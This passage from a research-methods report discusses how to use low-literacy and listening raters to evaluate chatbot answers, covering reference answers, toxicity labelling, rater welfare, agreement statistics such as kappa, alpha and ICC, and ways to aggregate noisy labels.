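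A lay rater's impression of accuracy is still useful if the team records it as "believed" rather than "accurate". A false answer that nearly everyone believes is more urgent to fix than one that nobody would act on. A true answer that few people believe probably needs rewording.

### Comparing answers with ones that doctors approved

Lay raters can help more with accuracy if they can compare an answer with one a doctor has approved. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on questions that cataract patients and their relatives had sent to a chatbot at a large hospital in an Indian city. GPT-4 had drafted the chatbot's replies, and doctors had approved or corrected them. The study kept 749 questions whose drafts the doctors had approved unchanged, and used those drafts as the reference answers.

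Karya workers then rated five of the models on 183 questions, 83 of them in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu or Kannada. For each answer, one worker marked on a three-point scale how closely its meaning matched the approved answer. The workers ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4o in every language except Telugu, and on average gave the same mark more than 70% of the time.

This is encouraging evidence that workers and GPT-4o compare meanings in similar ways, but it doesn't show that either can judge medical safety. Only GPT-4o rated factual correctness, which the two doctors who advised on the scoring gave the most weight. The 70% is not adjusted for chance, and because only one worker rated each answer, nobody can tell how often two workers would have agreed. The researchers also left out every question for which a doctor had corrected GPT-4, and a safety test probably matters most on those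 questions.

Raters don't need medical training to catch some of the models' mistakes. When one patient asked how long to avoid "saving" after surgery, meaning shaving, a model replied that the patient should not be saved for more than 15 days, which any attentive listener would reject. But when someone asked about eating chapati and puri on the day of surgery, some models answered yes and others advised against heavy or oily food. Both replies sound sensible, so a lay rater without the doctor's answer could only guess which was right.

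Raters who work only through speech could probably do this kind of matching. They would hear the doctor's answer, then the model's, and say whether both tell the patient to do the same thing. The task needs attention and memory but no medical knowledge.

The main weakness of using an approved answer is that it may not suit everyone. Advice for a patient in the city may be useless to someone who lives a day's journey from the hospital. Hamna and colleagues decided against reference answers partly because many of the questions people ask have no single right answer. Questions about doses usually do, but one of their examples is how to stop an elderly father eating salty snacks, which could be answered in several ways.

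### Combining listeners and experts

For advice about health, money or law, a sensible procedure starts with an expert checking the facts and removing answers with serious errors. Raters then hear the remaining answers, and staff ask what they would do rather than whether each answer is safe. Staff might ask, for example, "It is evening and this is your child. What would you do first? What would make you go to the clinic?" The expert then decides whether any of the raters' replies describe dangerous actions. If 6 of 20 listeners say they would mix the packet into a glass, and the expert judges that dangerous, the answer is unsafe for this audience and the developer should rewrite it.

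When the expert and the listeners disagree, the team should keep both judgments. It should rely on the expert for what a dose does to a child and on the listeners for whether they could follow the instructions. Averaging the two judgments into "somewhat safe" would hide whether the problem is the dose or the instructions.

Expert time is expensive, so a team with thousands of answers may want listeners to screen them first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. Listeners flag 16 of these, along with one in ten of the safe answers, which adds 98 false alarms. The expert then checks 114 answers instead of 1,000, but never sees four of the dangerous ones. If the expert also checks 100 of the unflagged answers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is only about 38%. This kind of screening is good enough for comparing early versions of a model, but not for approving a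 medical service.

If researchers planted errors to see how many of them listeners catch, they would be playing false medical advice to people who may remember it and have few ways to check it later. Staff should therefore correct every planted error aloud before each rater leaves, even if the rater leaves early.

### Why Pariksha kept people out of toxicity rating

Pariksha included a small safety test of its Hindi models. Watts and colleagues gave the models prompts written to draw out toxic replies, but did not ask Karya's workers to judge the replies "due to ethical concerns", which they do not specify. GPT-4 judged them instead. A program also searched the replies for words from Toxicity-200, a public collection of offensive word lists in many languages.

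The word list missed several toxic replies because it mostly contained words only in their basic forms. No human checked GPT-4's verdicts, so its mistakes are unknown. Based on those verdicts, even the least toxic model produced toxic text for about 10% of prompts, but a panel of Hindi speakers might have found a much higher or lower rate.

Other evidence suggests that the word list is almost useless for Hindi. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) had native speakers label short speech clips in 30 languages. A program that searched transcripts for the listed words found only 1–2% of the Hindi clips that raters had called toxic, and almost none of the Urdu ones. Poor transcripts were probably not the main cause, because a program trained on human labels found 66–79% of the toxic Hindi clips using transcripts from the same software. However, about seven in ten of the clips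 it flagged were not toxic.

There are serious reasons to shield poor workers from this material. The prompts are meant to produce abuse, and some of it probably targets the workers' own caste, religion or sex. Someone with no other income may not feel free to skip an item, even if the rules allow it. Many workers also rate at home, where children may overhear the material.

The objection to keeping poor people out of abuse labeling is that the standards will then come from GPT-4 and from whoever wrote the word list. One person interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of content moderation in languages with few digital resources, said, "It matters who is defining hate speech." Excluding people as raters also doesn't protect them as users, because if the finished chatbot insults a Dalit caller, she hears the insult without warning or pay.

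Both sides have a point about abuse, but the case for shielding raters from other safety labels is weak. Judging whether advice about a fever suits their village seldom distresses raters, so there is little ethical reason to leave it to GPT-4. A team can also learn about local standards of offence while exposing raters to less abuse, by asking groups which words would insult someone and who may use them to whom.

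Little is known about the safety judgments of low-literacy raters, and ethical caution is only one reason. People interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* said that technology companies had always underfunded labelling in languages of "less profitable regions". Expert time is also expensive, and most abuse datasets consist of written posts, so labelling them requires reading.

### Labels from people who know the abuse

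The Uli project in India took the opposite approach to Pariksha and recruited people because they had encountered abuse. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers labelled about 7,700 Twitter posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Many had experienced abuse themselves or worked with people who had. All placed themselves on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum, and at least a third were Muslim or Dalit. Twenty people started and sixteen stayed to the end.

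Direct experience seems to help people recognise abuse that avoids obvious slurs. A researcher interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* described harassment survivors who recognised that coded messages attacking Muslim women were part of a wider pattern. Arora and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which programs trained on feminist activists' labels did better than those trained on amateurs' labels.

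The Uli raters still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.26 to 0.72 across languages and questions. They agreed most on whether a Tamil post was explicit or aggressive, and least on whether an English post would be abusive if its target were a woman or a member of a sexual minority.

Missing context was part of the problem. The researchers had removed the names of the people in each conversation, and practice rounds showed that raters imagined different targets for the posts. So the researchers split the question in two. One question asked whether a post was gendered abuse when aimed at a person of a marginalised gender, and the other asked whether it was gendered abuse when not aimed at such a person.

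The new wording may have caused its own confusion, because the paper explains the "not aimed" question in two incompatible ways. One explanation covers openly misogynistic posts, and the other covers posts that become abusive only when the target is a woman or belongs to a sexual minority. If raters used the first explanation, they should nearly always have labelled a post abusive with such a target if they labelled it abusive without one. Yet one Hindi rater labelled posts abusive without such a target but not with one twice, and another did so 412 times.

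A question with that many conditions would be even harder to follow by phone. A better question would describe one scene, such as "A stranger says this to your sister. Is it abuse?", and a separate trial would change the speaker or the target.

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 African languages and relied on local knowledge more than on personal experience of abuse. The team could not find suitable raters on the usual crowd-working platforms, so they trained between 3 and 11 native speakers per language and appointed another to check quality. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral.

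Local knowledge matters because a word can be friendly in one place and insulting in another. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A Hausa speaker from the north and a Pidgin speaker from the south could therefore give it opposite labels and both be right about how it is used where they live.

Agreement ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. In several languages, native speakers had first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and Muhammad and colleagues think this raised agreement in Hausa and Zulu.

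These figures also can't be compared directly with Uli's. *AfriHate* used a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, while alpha accounts for some labels being more common than others. Suppose two people sort posts into "abusive" and "not abusive", each uses "not abusive" 90% of the time, and they agree on 86% of posts. That version of kappa would be 0.72, but alpha would be about 0.22.

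The *AfriHate* labels contained information that a general model lacked. A small model trained on them scored an average of 78 out of 100 at reproducing the raters' labels, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o scored about 62 without examples and about 71 with 20. GPT-4o is now old, and the trained model may partly have learned these particular raters' habits. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that an LLM judge can predict what offends people in Kano or Kigali.

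Neither project recruited low-literacy raters. Most of Uli's raters came from big cities, and everyone in both projects had to read posts. The projects' standards may also be wrong for a chatbot. The activists who advised on Uli wanted a tool that would hide abuse from the people targeted, and they were willing to let it hide too much. If a health service trained its chatbot to be equally cautious, the chatbot might refuse to discuss sex or contraception.

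### What changes when raters hear the words

Speech can be abusive even when its transcript looks harmless. Costa-jussà and colleagues give the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", which could be sympathy or a threat. Their raters first said whether a clip was toxic. If it was, they said whether the cause was particular words, a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a threat. This two-step question needs no reading and would work well on a keypad.

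*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked eleven Mandarin speakers similar questions about 52,000 clips. Raters blamed specific words in almost 8,000 clips and a threatening tone in only about 560. But a program had chosen nearly all the clips because their transcripts looked toxic, so the collection, like *MuTox*, probably misses most abuse that depends on tone alone.

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer English collection, which includes 6,728 clips that are toxic only because of how the speaker sounds. For many of these, GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences and an expressive synthetic voice spoke them in a sarcastic, frightening or sexual way, so the number doesn't measure how common such speech is. But the clips show that a synthetic voice can make harmless text offensive, at least to the two experts who labelled them and agreed well (kappa 0.82). A developer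 who changes a chatbot's voice should have listeners check it again, even if the text stays the same.

Software that detects abuse directly from sound may eventually help. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, tested a method that needs only a few labelled examples in ten languages and came within one to three points of a fully trained system. But according to Luo and colleagues, the recordings in that test are labelled only for profanity, so a good score doesn't mean the software would detect a polite threat.

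A synthetic voice can also hide abuse by mispronouncing a slur so badly that nobody recognises it, and the rater will correctly report that she heard nothing offensive. It may also make a harmless word sound insulting. In Hindi, dropping the puff of breath in *bhai* ("brother") turns it into *bai*, a common word for a maid. A native speaker should compare the audio with the text before raters hear it. When a rater reports an insult, staff should ask which word she heard, because the voice may be at fault, not the model.

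The length of spoken answers is another difficulty. Costa-jussà and colleagues kept their clips between 2 and 8 seconds, because shorter ones were hard to interpret and longer ones could overload raters. A 100-word answer read aloud lasts more than four times as long as their longest clip. Raters could press a key as soon as something sounds wrong, which would record where the problem is so they wouldn't have to remember it. The same key could stop the clip.

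A loudspeaker also plays abuse to everyone in the room. Earphones mostly solve this, but the problem returns when a rater explains her label aloud, since she may have to repeat a slur or describe a sexual remark in front of her family. Explanations should be optional for safety labels, and staff can offer to take them later in private.

### Harm to raters and how to limit it

People who can recognise abuse from experience may also be the people it hurts most. The Uli team held discussions with more than 30 activists and researchers, many of whom had been targets of online abuse. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reports that targets described constant fatigue, panic and anxiety, and that fatigue was the most prominent effect of hate speech. This is only indirect evidence about raters, because receiving abuse is different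 from labelling abuse aimed at strangers, but it is still a good reason to be careful when recruiting survivors.

Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have gone to court over the psychological effects of work they did through Sama, which also employed OpenAI's labellers. Moderators may have to watch videos of killings, so their experience doesn't show how often labelling a chatbot's words causes harm. Smaller projects can also put labellers at risk. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* said that, because they lacked money, they often had undergraduates label hate speech and could not offer them mental health support.

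The most common protection is permission to stop. Raters for *MuTox* could opt out, raters for *ToxicTone* and *AfriHate* could quit at any time, and raters for Uli could also skip single questions. None of these projects reports measuring whether being able to stop reduced distress. Four people left Uli, but Arora and colleagues do not say whether the material was the reason.

Permission to stop may not help raters much if they think leaving would break a promise, as many people in the Gambian consent study did. A skip key that works at any time, doesn't reduce their pay and prompts no questions would be more convincing.

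Limiting how much abuse each rater hears helps even those who are unwilling to refuse it. The *ToxicTone* raters each judged about 19,000 clips in six weeks, about 6,000 of them toxic. A chatbot project could manage with far fewer toxic items per rater. If five people label each of 300 abusive answers and the work is split evenly among 60 raters, each hears 25. Spreading the work this way exposes more people to some abuse, so staff should ask beforehand which subjects each person wants to avoid.

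Some protections for image moderators have no good equivalent for audio. A moderator can view an image blurred or in greyscale, but the nearest substitute for a recording is a transcript, which a low-literacy rater can't use. A flat synthetic voice could repeat the words with less force, but the rater could then judge only the words and not the tone.

Counselling should be free, private, in the rater's own language, and available by phone to people who can't travel. Time spent with a counsellor should count as paid work, or raters will lose money by asking for help. The counsellor should not tell project staff who called.

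A project could check whether its protections work by asking raters about sleep, fear and unwanted memories before they start, when they finish and a month later. It should also ask raters who quit, since a survey of only those who stayed would miss anyone who left because of the material.

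## Checking agreement and deciding how many raters are needed

A team needs to know how far to trust its labels before using them to train or test a model. Most teams look at how often raters agree, and pay more people to judge each item if agreement is low. But different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same raters, and raters sometimes disagree for good reasons.

### Four measures and one small table

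Suppose Asha and Meena both hear two answers to each of four questions. They score every answer from 1 to 10 and say which answer in each pair they prefer.

| Question about | Asha's scores | Asha prefers | Meena's scores | Meena prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fever | 9 and 8 | First | 8 and 9 | Second |
| A loan | 7 and 6 | First | 7 and 5 | First |
| Seeds | 4 and 5 | Second | 4 and 3 | First |
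| A land dispute | 1 and 2 | Second | 2 and 3 | Second |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Asha and Meena prefer the same answer on two of four questions, so their percentage agreement is 50%.

Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Each woman chose the first answer half the time, so two people guessing at those rates would agree 50% of the time, as often as the women did. Kappa is therefore (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

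Krippendorff's alpha instead compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. Two of the eight preference labels drawn at random would differ 57% of the time. Asha and Meena differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.50/0.57, or about 0.13. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa here because it corrects for the small number of labels. Alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

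The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater is 0.92, which means that 92% of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between answers. Both women think the fever answers are good and the land dispute answers are terrible, and their scores never differ by more than two points.

The same two raters can correctly be given 0.92 on one measure and 0 on another. For preference labels, the 0 matters more, because raters can have a high ICC and still disagree about which answer is better.

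### Why the same listeners got 0.81 and 0.01

Broukhim and colleagues got a similar result in their reading and listening experiment. The listeners' average scores had an ICC of 0.81, but alpha for their preference labels was 0.01. For readers, the figures were 0.74 and 0.03.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a panel with individuals, since the ICC for a single listener was only 0.31, and part comes from the problem in Asha and Meena's table. But the main reason for the near-zero alpha seems to be how the researchers recorded the labels. Raters received the answers in different orders, and this version of alpha used the position of the preferred answer, so two listeners who liked the same answer could count as disagreeing. A second version, which accounted for order and treated a tie as a smaller disagreement than an opposite choice, was still low, at 0.16 for listeners and 0.22 for readers.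 A team can avoid the problem by recording which answer the rater chose and not just which key she pressed.

Kappa can also drop to 0 even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they know about a person's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because that much agreement was expected by chance, given how often each person accepted pairs. On another question, where both labels were common, agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985.

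This matters for safety labels, because most answers from a good chatbot are safe. *Beyond Factual QA* (2026) used Gwet's AC2 instead, because alpha can mislead when ratings are lopsided. In the *PairPref* case, Gwet's measure would be about 0.99. But two raters who press "safe" every time without listening would also score close to 1. It is better to give every rater a batch with plenty of dangerous answers and report agreement on that batch separately.

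### What a team gains by averaging

Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their individual errors. As in the earlier comparison of people with LLM judges, let V be the variance of true quality and E the variance of a rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater is then:

r = V / (V + E)

If k raters make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves V unchanged and divides E by k. Writing the result in terms of r gives:

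reliability of k raters = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the Broukhim experiment, r was 0.312 for a single listener. Nine listeners should therefore reach 9 × 0.312 / (1 + 8 × 0.312), or about 0.80, close to the observed 0.81. Six would reach 0.73 and seven 0.76, so a team that wants at least 0.75 needs seven. The table converts these numbers into rating time, using the experiment's averages of 136 seconds to hear and judge a pair and 79 seconds to read and judge one.

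| Raters | r | Raters needed for 0.75 | Hours for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.241 | 10 | 219 |
| Listeners | 0.312 | 7 | 264 |
| A new group of listeners, if r fell to 0.15 | 0.15 | 17 | 642 |

At $5 an hour, the 264 hours would cost about $1,300 and the 642 hours about $3,200. The last row is hypothetical because nobody seems to have measured r for low-literacy raters. But r fell to about 0.15 in English when Broukhim and colleagues used a higher-pitched voice on a smaller set of questions.

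The first two rows' estimate that listening takes only 20% more rater time than reading is too optimistic to plan around. Each listener takes longer, and the estimate assumes that fewer listeners are needed, but the difference in r between listeners and readers was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). If r were 0.28 for both, each group would need eight raters, and listening would take 302 hours compared with 176 for reading. For listeners alone, the uncertainty range for r is 0.23 to 0.38, so a study could need anywhere from 5 to 11 of them.

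These values of r also describe scores for single answers. For preference labels, the order-adjusted alpha of 0.16 is a better guide, and it implies about 17 listeners per pair even for literate Americans. A team training a reward model may need fewer, because the model can learn from thousands of pairs even if individual labels are unreliable. Reliability matters more when the team will act on each label, for example when it decides whether a particular answer is safe to release.

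Adding raters can also be the wrong remedy. When people heard the earlier conversation in a single voice, r fell to 0.032, and the formula would give 91 as the number of raters needed. But nearly half of those listeners gave almost every answer the same score. Fixing the audio would be much cheaper than hiring 91 people.

### More raters or more items

With a fixed budget, using more raters per item means rating fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five raters per item as common practice. Some projects use more. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine people scored each of 300 answers.

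Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one that matched human labels as well as possible and one with 30% of its labels scrambled, and counted the ratings needed to tell them apart. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all labelled for safety. When they judged the models against the most common human label, they needed about 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. When they compared the full spread of labels, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 100 people per conversation. That covers only ten conversations, too few to represent everything people ask a health service.

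The study also shows why a team can't treat every rating as independent. In a collection of social media comments, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation ignored this, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but the number rose to 2,500 once it took the batches into account. Similarly, if 60 low-literacy raters each judge 100 pairs, the team can't treat the 6,000 labels as independent, because they come from only 60 people.

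Ranking a few systems takes fewer judgments per item, because the errors average out over many items. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic voices from more than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages. They then checked how many raters would have given nearly the same ranking, defined as a rank correlation of at least 0.95. About 100 raters were enough for seven systems, and about 200 for five. The shorter list probably needed more raters because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a list of five, which is below the threshold, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven.

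The study shows that a large Indian workforce can judge audio and produce a stable ranking. These raters also saw each sentence as text, so the study is not evidence about people who can't read.

### Telling noise from real disagreement

Raters may disagree because they choose almost at random or because they want different things. Averaging the choices of more raters reduces the effect of random choices but hides real differences in what raters want. To tell the two causes apart, a team can show each rater some of the same pairs again after a few days, with the answers in the opposite order, and check how often she picks the same answer.

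Even literate raters often change their minds when they judge the same pair of answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs this difference could be chance. These people could see both answers side by side, so a project should not reject a rater who listens on a phone for being no more consistent.

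Self-agreement sets a limit on how much two groups can agree. Suppose that readers repeat their own choice 68% of the time and low-literacy listeners 58%. If everyone has a favourite in each pair and picks it with a fixed probability, readers pick theirs 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) and listeners 70%. If a reader and a listener always had the same favourite, they would agree on 62% of pairs:

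0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If they agree on 62%, the listeners are noisier but want the same things. If they agree on only 50%, they must have opposite favourites on about half of the pairs. This calculation is crude, because people care more about some pairs than others, and a rater who remembers her first answer will seem more consistent than she is. It is still much more informative than the 50% alone.

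*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports raters who were consistent with themselves but not with each other. They judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Yet alpha between raters was 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters probably disagreed because they had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, not because they were careless.

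People also seem to be more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people judged machine translations, and their agreement with their own repeated judgments (alpha) was 0.51 when they compared pairs and 0.40 when they used a five-point scale.

If calling people back is impractical, a team can look for circular preferences, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin will fail this test a quarter of the time. The order of the answers matters, because a rater who always chooses the first answer will pass if she hears A then B, B then C, and A then C, but will fail if the last pair starts with C. The paper is purely theoretical, so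 nobody should drop a rater on this test alone.

### The risk in removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that some raters in two public datasets contradicted themselves. One person rated the same exchange three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, though it was only a user saying "Hello" and the chatbot offering to help. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. It can be tempting to drop raters who contradict themselves like this.

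But dropping inconsistent raters changes the result as well as the noise. In one dataset, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that unstable judgments make a dataset too permissive, though they say nobody has yet shown that this filtering produces a better reward model. Another possibility is that some consistent raters gave high scores without judging each request, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent but provides no useful information.

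The risk is greater for low-literacy raters. If the task is unfamiliar, their first few sessions will probably be their least consistent, and a strict filter could remove most of the group the project set out to hear from. Giving them more practice first is better. A team that does filter should report the results with and without the removed raters, and how many it removed from each group.

A rater's consistency with herself also can't show whether she understood the question the same way as other raters, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" can still answer consistently.

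### The Dawid–Skene method

A team can give some raters less weight instead of dropping them. The standard method is a model Dawid and Skene published in the late 1970s, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls one of the most influential in its field. The model jointly estimates how accurate each rater is and which answer is better, without anyone supplying the right answers.

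Suppose Asha, Meena and Ravi all judge the same 200 pairs, with no ties:

| Pattern | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 98 |
| Only Ravi differs | 66 |
| Only Meena differs | 18 |
| Only Asha differs | 18 |

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each pattern favours the first and second answers equally often.

The method starts by treating the majority choice as correct. On that basis, Asha and Meena are each right on 182 pairs (91%) and Ravi on 134 (67%).

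It then uses those accuracies to work out how likely each verdict is to be right. Where Ravi alone differs, the chance that the two women are right is:

(0.91 × 0.91 × 0.33) / (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.33 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.67) ≈ 0.98

When the two women disagree, their votes cancel out because they are equally accurate. Ravi's vote then decides the majority, which is right only 67% of the time.

Next, the method recalculates each person's accuracy from these probabilities. Ravi no longer gets full credit for the 36 pairs on which he had the deciding vote, so his accuracy falls to 61%, while Asha's and Meena's fall to 90%. The method repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing, at 60% for Ravi and 90% each for Asha and Meena. A majority vote would have treated those 36 pairs as settled two to one, but under this method the two possible choices in each pair are about equally likely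 to be correct.

The full version estimates each rater's accuracy separately for each correct answer, so it can also detect someone who leans towards pressing 1. *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out the steps for two options. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference labels with ties. Three options require estimating six numbers per rater, which is far too many for someone who has judged only 20 pairs.

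A bigger problem is that the method assumes each pair has one true preference. Suppose Ravi is the only low-literacy rater of the three. He might be careless, or he might listen closely and want different advice than the two women do. The table could look the same in both cases, and the method would mark him down either way. Huang and colleagues write that the term "true preference" is not meant to force a single correct answer, but the procedure still produces only one label per pair. A team can reduce the danger by running the method separately for low-literacy raters and fluent readers, with at least three people from each group judging each pair.

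The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If all three share a bias towards confident-sounding answers, it will count the answers they prefer as correct and score all three raters highly.

### Inferring attention from preferences

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find inattentive raters when each person judges different questions. Every pair contains one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive people should choose the stronger model more often, while people who click at random should choose it half the time. The formula is:

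chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (w − 1/2)

Here w is how often a fully attentive person prefers the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If w is 0.74 and a rater chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, her attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24, or 0.5. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's estimates how attentiveness varies across the raters.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. Dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive users had no stronger model to prefer.

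Cai and Li's test involved no real people, and the version they tested assumes that everyone has the same w. That assumption is risky for low-literacy raters. The stronger model may write longer sentences and use more formal words, so a careful listener might choose it only 55% of the time. The formula would give her an attentiveness of 0.21, and the team would probably throw out her labels. Cai and Li suggest estimating w by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples, but raters would then be judged against the experts' taste. They also suggest clustering users when their questions differ. A rating project could also estimate w from careful low-literacy raters, but it would first need another way to identify them.

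Fifty choices also leave a wide margin of error, about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when w is 0.74.

### Control items for listeners

Control items check attention more directly. For listeners, the best ones depend on hearing rather than knowledge or taste. Anand and colleagues first asked candidates to choose between a clean recording and an obviously damaged one. A team could also pair a sensible answer to a question about fever with an answer about repairing a bicycle, or have the voice say "for this one, please press 3".

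Another option is to play the same answer twice, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* did with written answers. The right response is a tie, so nobody has to decide which advice is better. But many people in Bangalore claimed to see a difference between two identical videos, so a rater who doesn't call a tie may still have been listening closely.

The risk arises when educated staff write items about advice. Suppose a mother asks what to do about a child's cough, and staff decide that "Take him to the district hospital" is obviously better than "Ask the village health worker to look at him first". A rater who knows that the hospital is four hours away and that the health worker has the right medicine may choose the second answer. The project would then record a failure even though she was paying attention.

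A few such items can cause many careful raters to fail. Suppose a rater has to get at least six of eight control items right, each with two options. Someone pressing keys at random will pass 14% of the time, and a careful rater who gets each item right 90% of the time will pass 96% of the time. Now suppose that on two of the items, people in the careful rater's area reasonably prefer the answer that staff marked wrong. If she always gives the local answer to those two, she has to get all of the other six right, and her chance of passing falls to 53%.

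A brief search found no study that measured how often control items reject valid judgments. The closest case is the training for SpeechPref, where Cho and colleagues required listeners to match the researchers' choices. Nobody knows what listeners who never matched those choices would have preferred.

Local people, including some who don't read, can help by dictating the items. The team can then try the items on a dozen other local people, and should keep only the ones that nearly everyone gets right. The people who dictate the items may still be better off or better educated than the raters, so the people who try them should be as varied as the raters will be.

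Spoken reasons help with the remaining cases. When a rater fails an item, staff can ask her why before deciding anything. If she says the hospital is too far away, she heard both answers and the item is flawed. If several raters give the same reason, the team should drop the item and reinstate any raters rejected for failing it.

However, a rater can give a good reason for an invalid label. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time. After choosing one answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant praised the other as specific and accurate, although it was partly wrong. So a reason shows that a rater understood the answer in front of her, but not that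 she originally preferred it.

The result also suggests that confirmation steps may miss errors, because a rater may accept the wrong answer when a phone system plays it back as her choice. Wu told participants what they had chosen without asking whether it was right, so a direct question would probably catch more errors. To test this, a team should play back the wrong choice a few times during practice and then tell raters that it did so.

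### Using an LLM judge to decide where to add raters

Close pairs of answers need more raters than easy ones. Broukhim and colleagues found that an LLM judge can give some indication of which pairs are close. People tended to agree more with each other when the judge's scores for the two answers were far apart. The link was modest, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.40 for three judges.

The researchers sorted the pairs by the judge's gap and checked how often a single person's choice matched the whole panel's. Among listeners, it matched 76% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps and 52% in the fifth with the smallest. Both figures are somewhat inflated because that person was also on the panel. They suggest using two listeners when the gap exceeds nine points out of 100 and three otherwise, which saves a third of the cost on the easy pairs.

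The idea is sensible, but only a fifth of the pairs were that easy, so this version saves about 7% overall. For 1,000 pairs, that is 200 fewer judgments, or under eight hours out of 113.

This method may save nothing in other languages, because it works only if the gap between the judge's scores reflects a difference people also notice. In the Samiksha pilot, LLM judges' scores barely tracked people's and were nearly all close to the top. Most gaps between such scores would be noise, so the team would be removing raters from pairs more or less at random. A confidently wrong judge would be worse, because the team would remove raters from pairs where people would have noticed the mistake. Even in English, LLM judges' scores seemed to match listeners' less well when Broukhim and colleagues changed the voice, though with 30 questions this could be chance.

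A team can test the method in its own language by having nine listeners rate 100 pairs and checking whether the judge's gap predicts how much they agree. The test would take about 34 hours. The method saves eight hours per 1,000 pairs, so the test is worthwhile only for projects with more than about 4,500 pairs.

Replacing human raters entirely with a model requires stronger evidence. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace them. It recommends at least three human raters, because with two the test only shows which of them the model resembles more. If the model is meant to replace low-literacy raters, the people in the test should be low-literacy raters too.

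A simpler way to allocate raters needs no LLM judge. Three people judge every pair, and the team adds two more whenever the first three disagree. If each person picks the better answer 80% of the time, the first three will all agree on 52% of pairs, and the team will need about four judgments per pair on average. Three people choosing at random would also all agree a quarter of the time, so control items are still necessary. If a low-literacy listener disagrees with two fluent readers, the extra raters should come from both groups, because two more readers would probably outvote the listener.

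## How the choice of raters changes the reward model

The choice of raters affects a chatbot's users only if different groups give different labels, the reward model learns the difference, and the finished model's answers still show it. Researchers have tested each step, but almost always with people who read well.

### Do groups give different labels?

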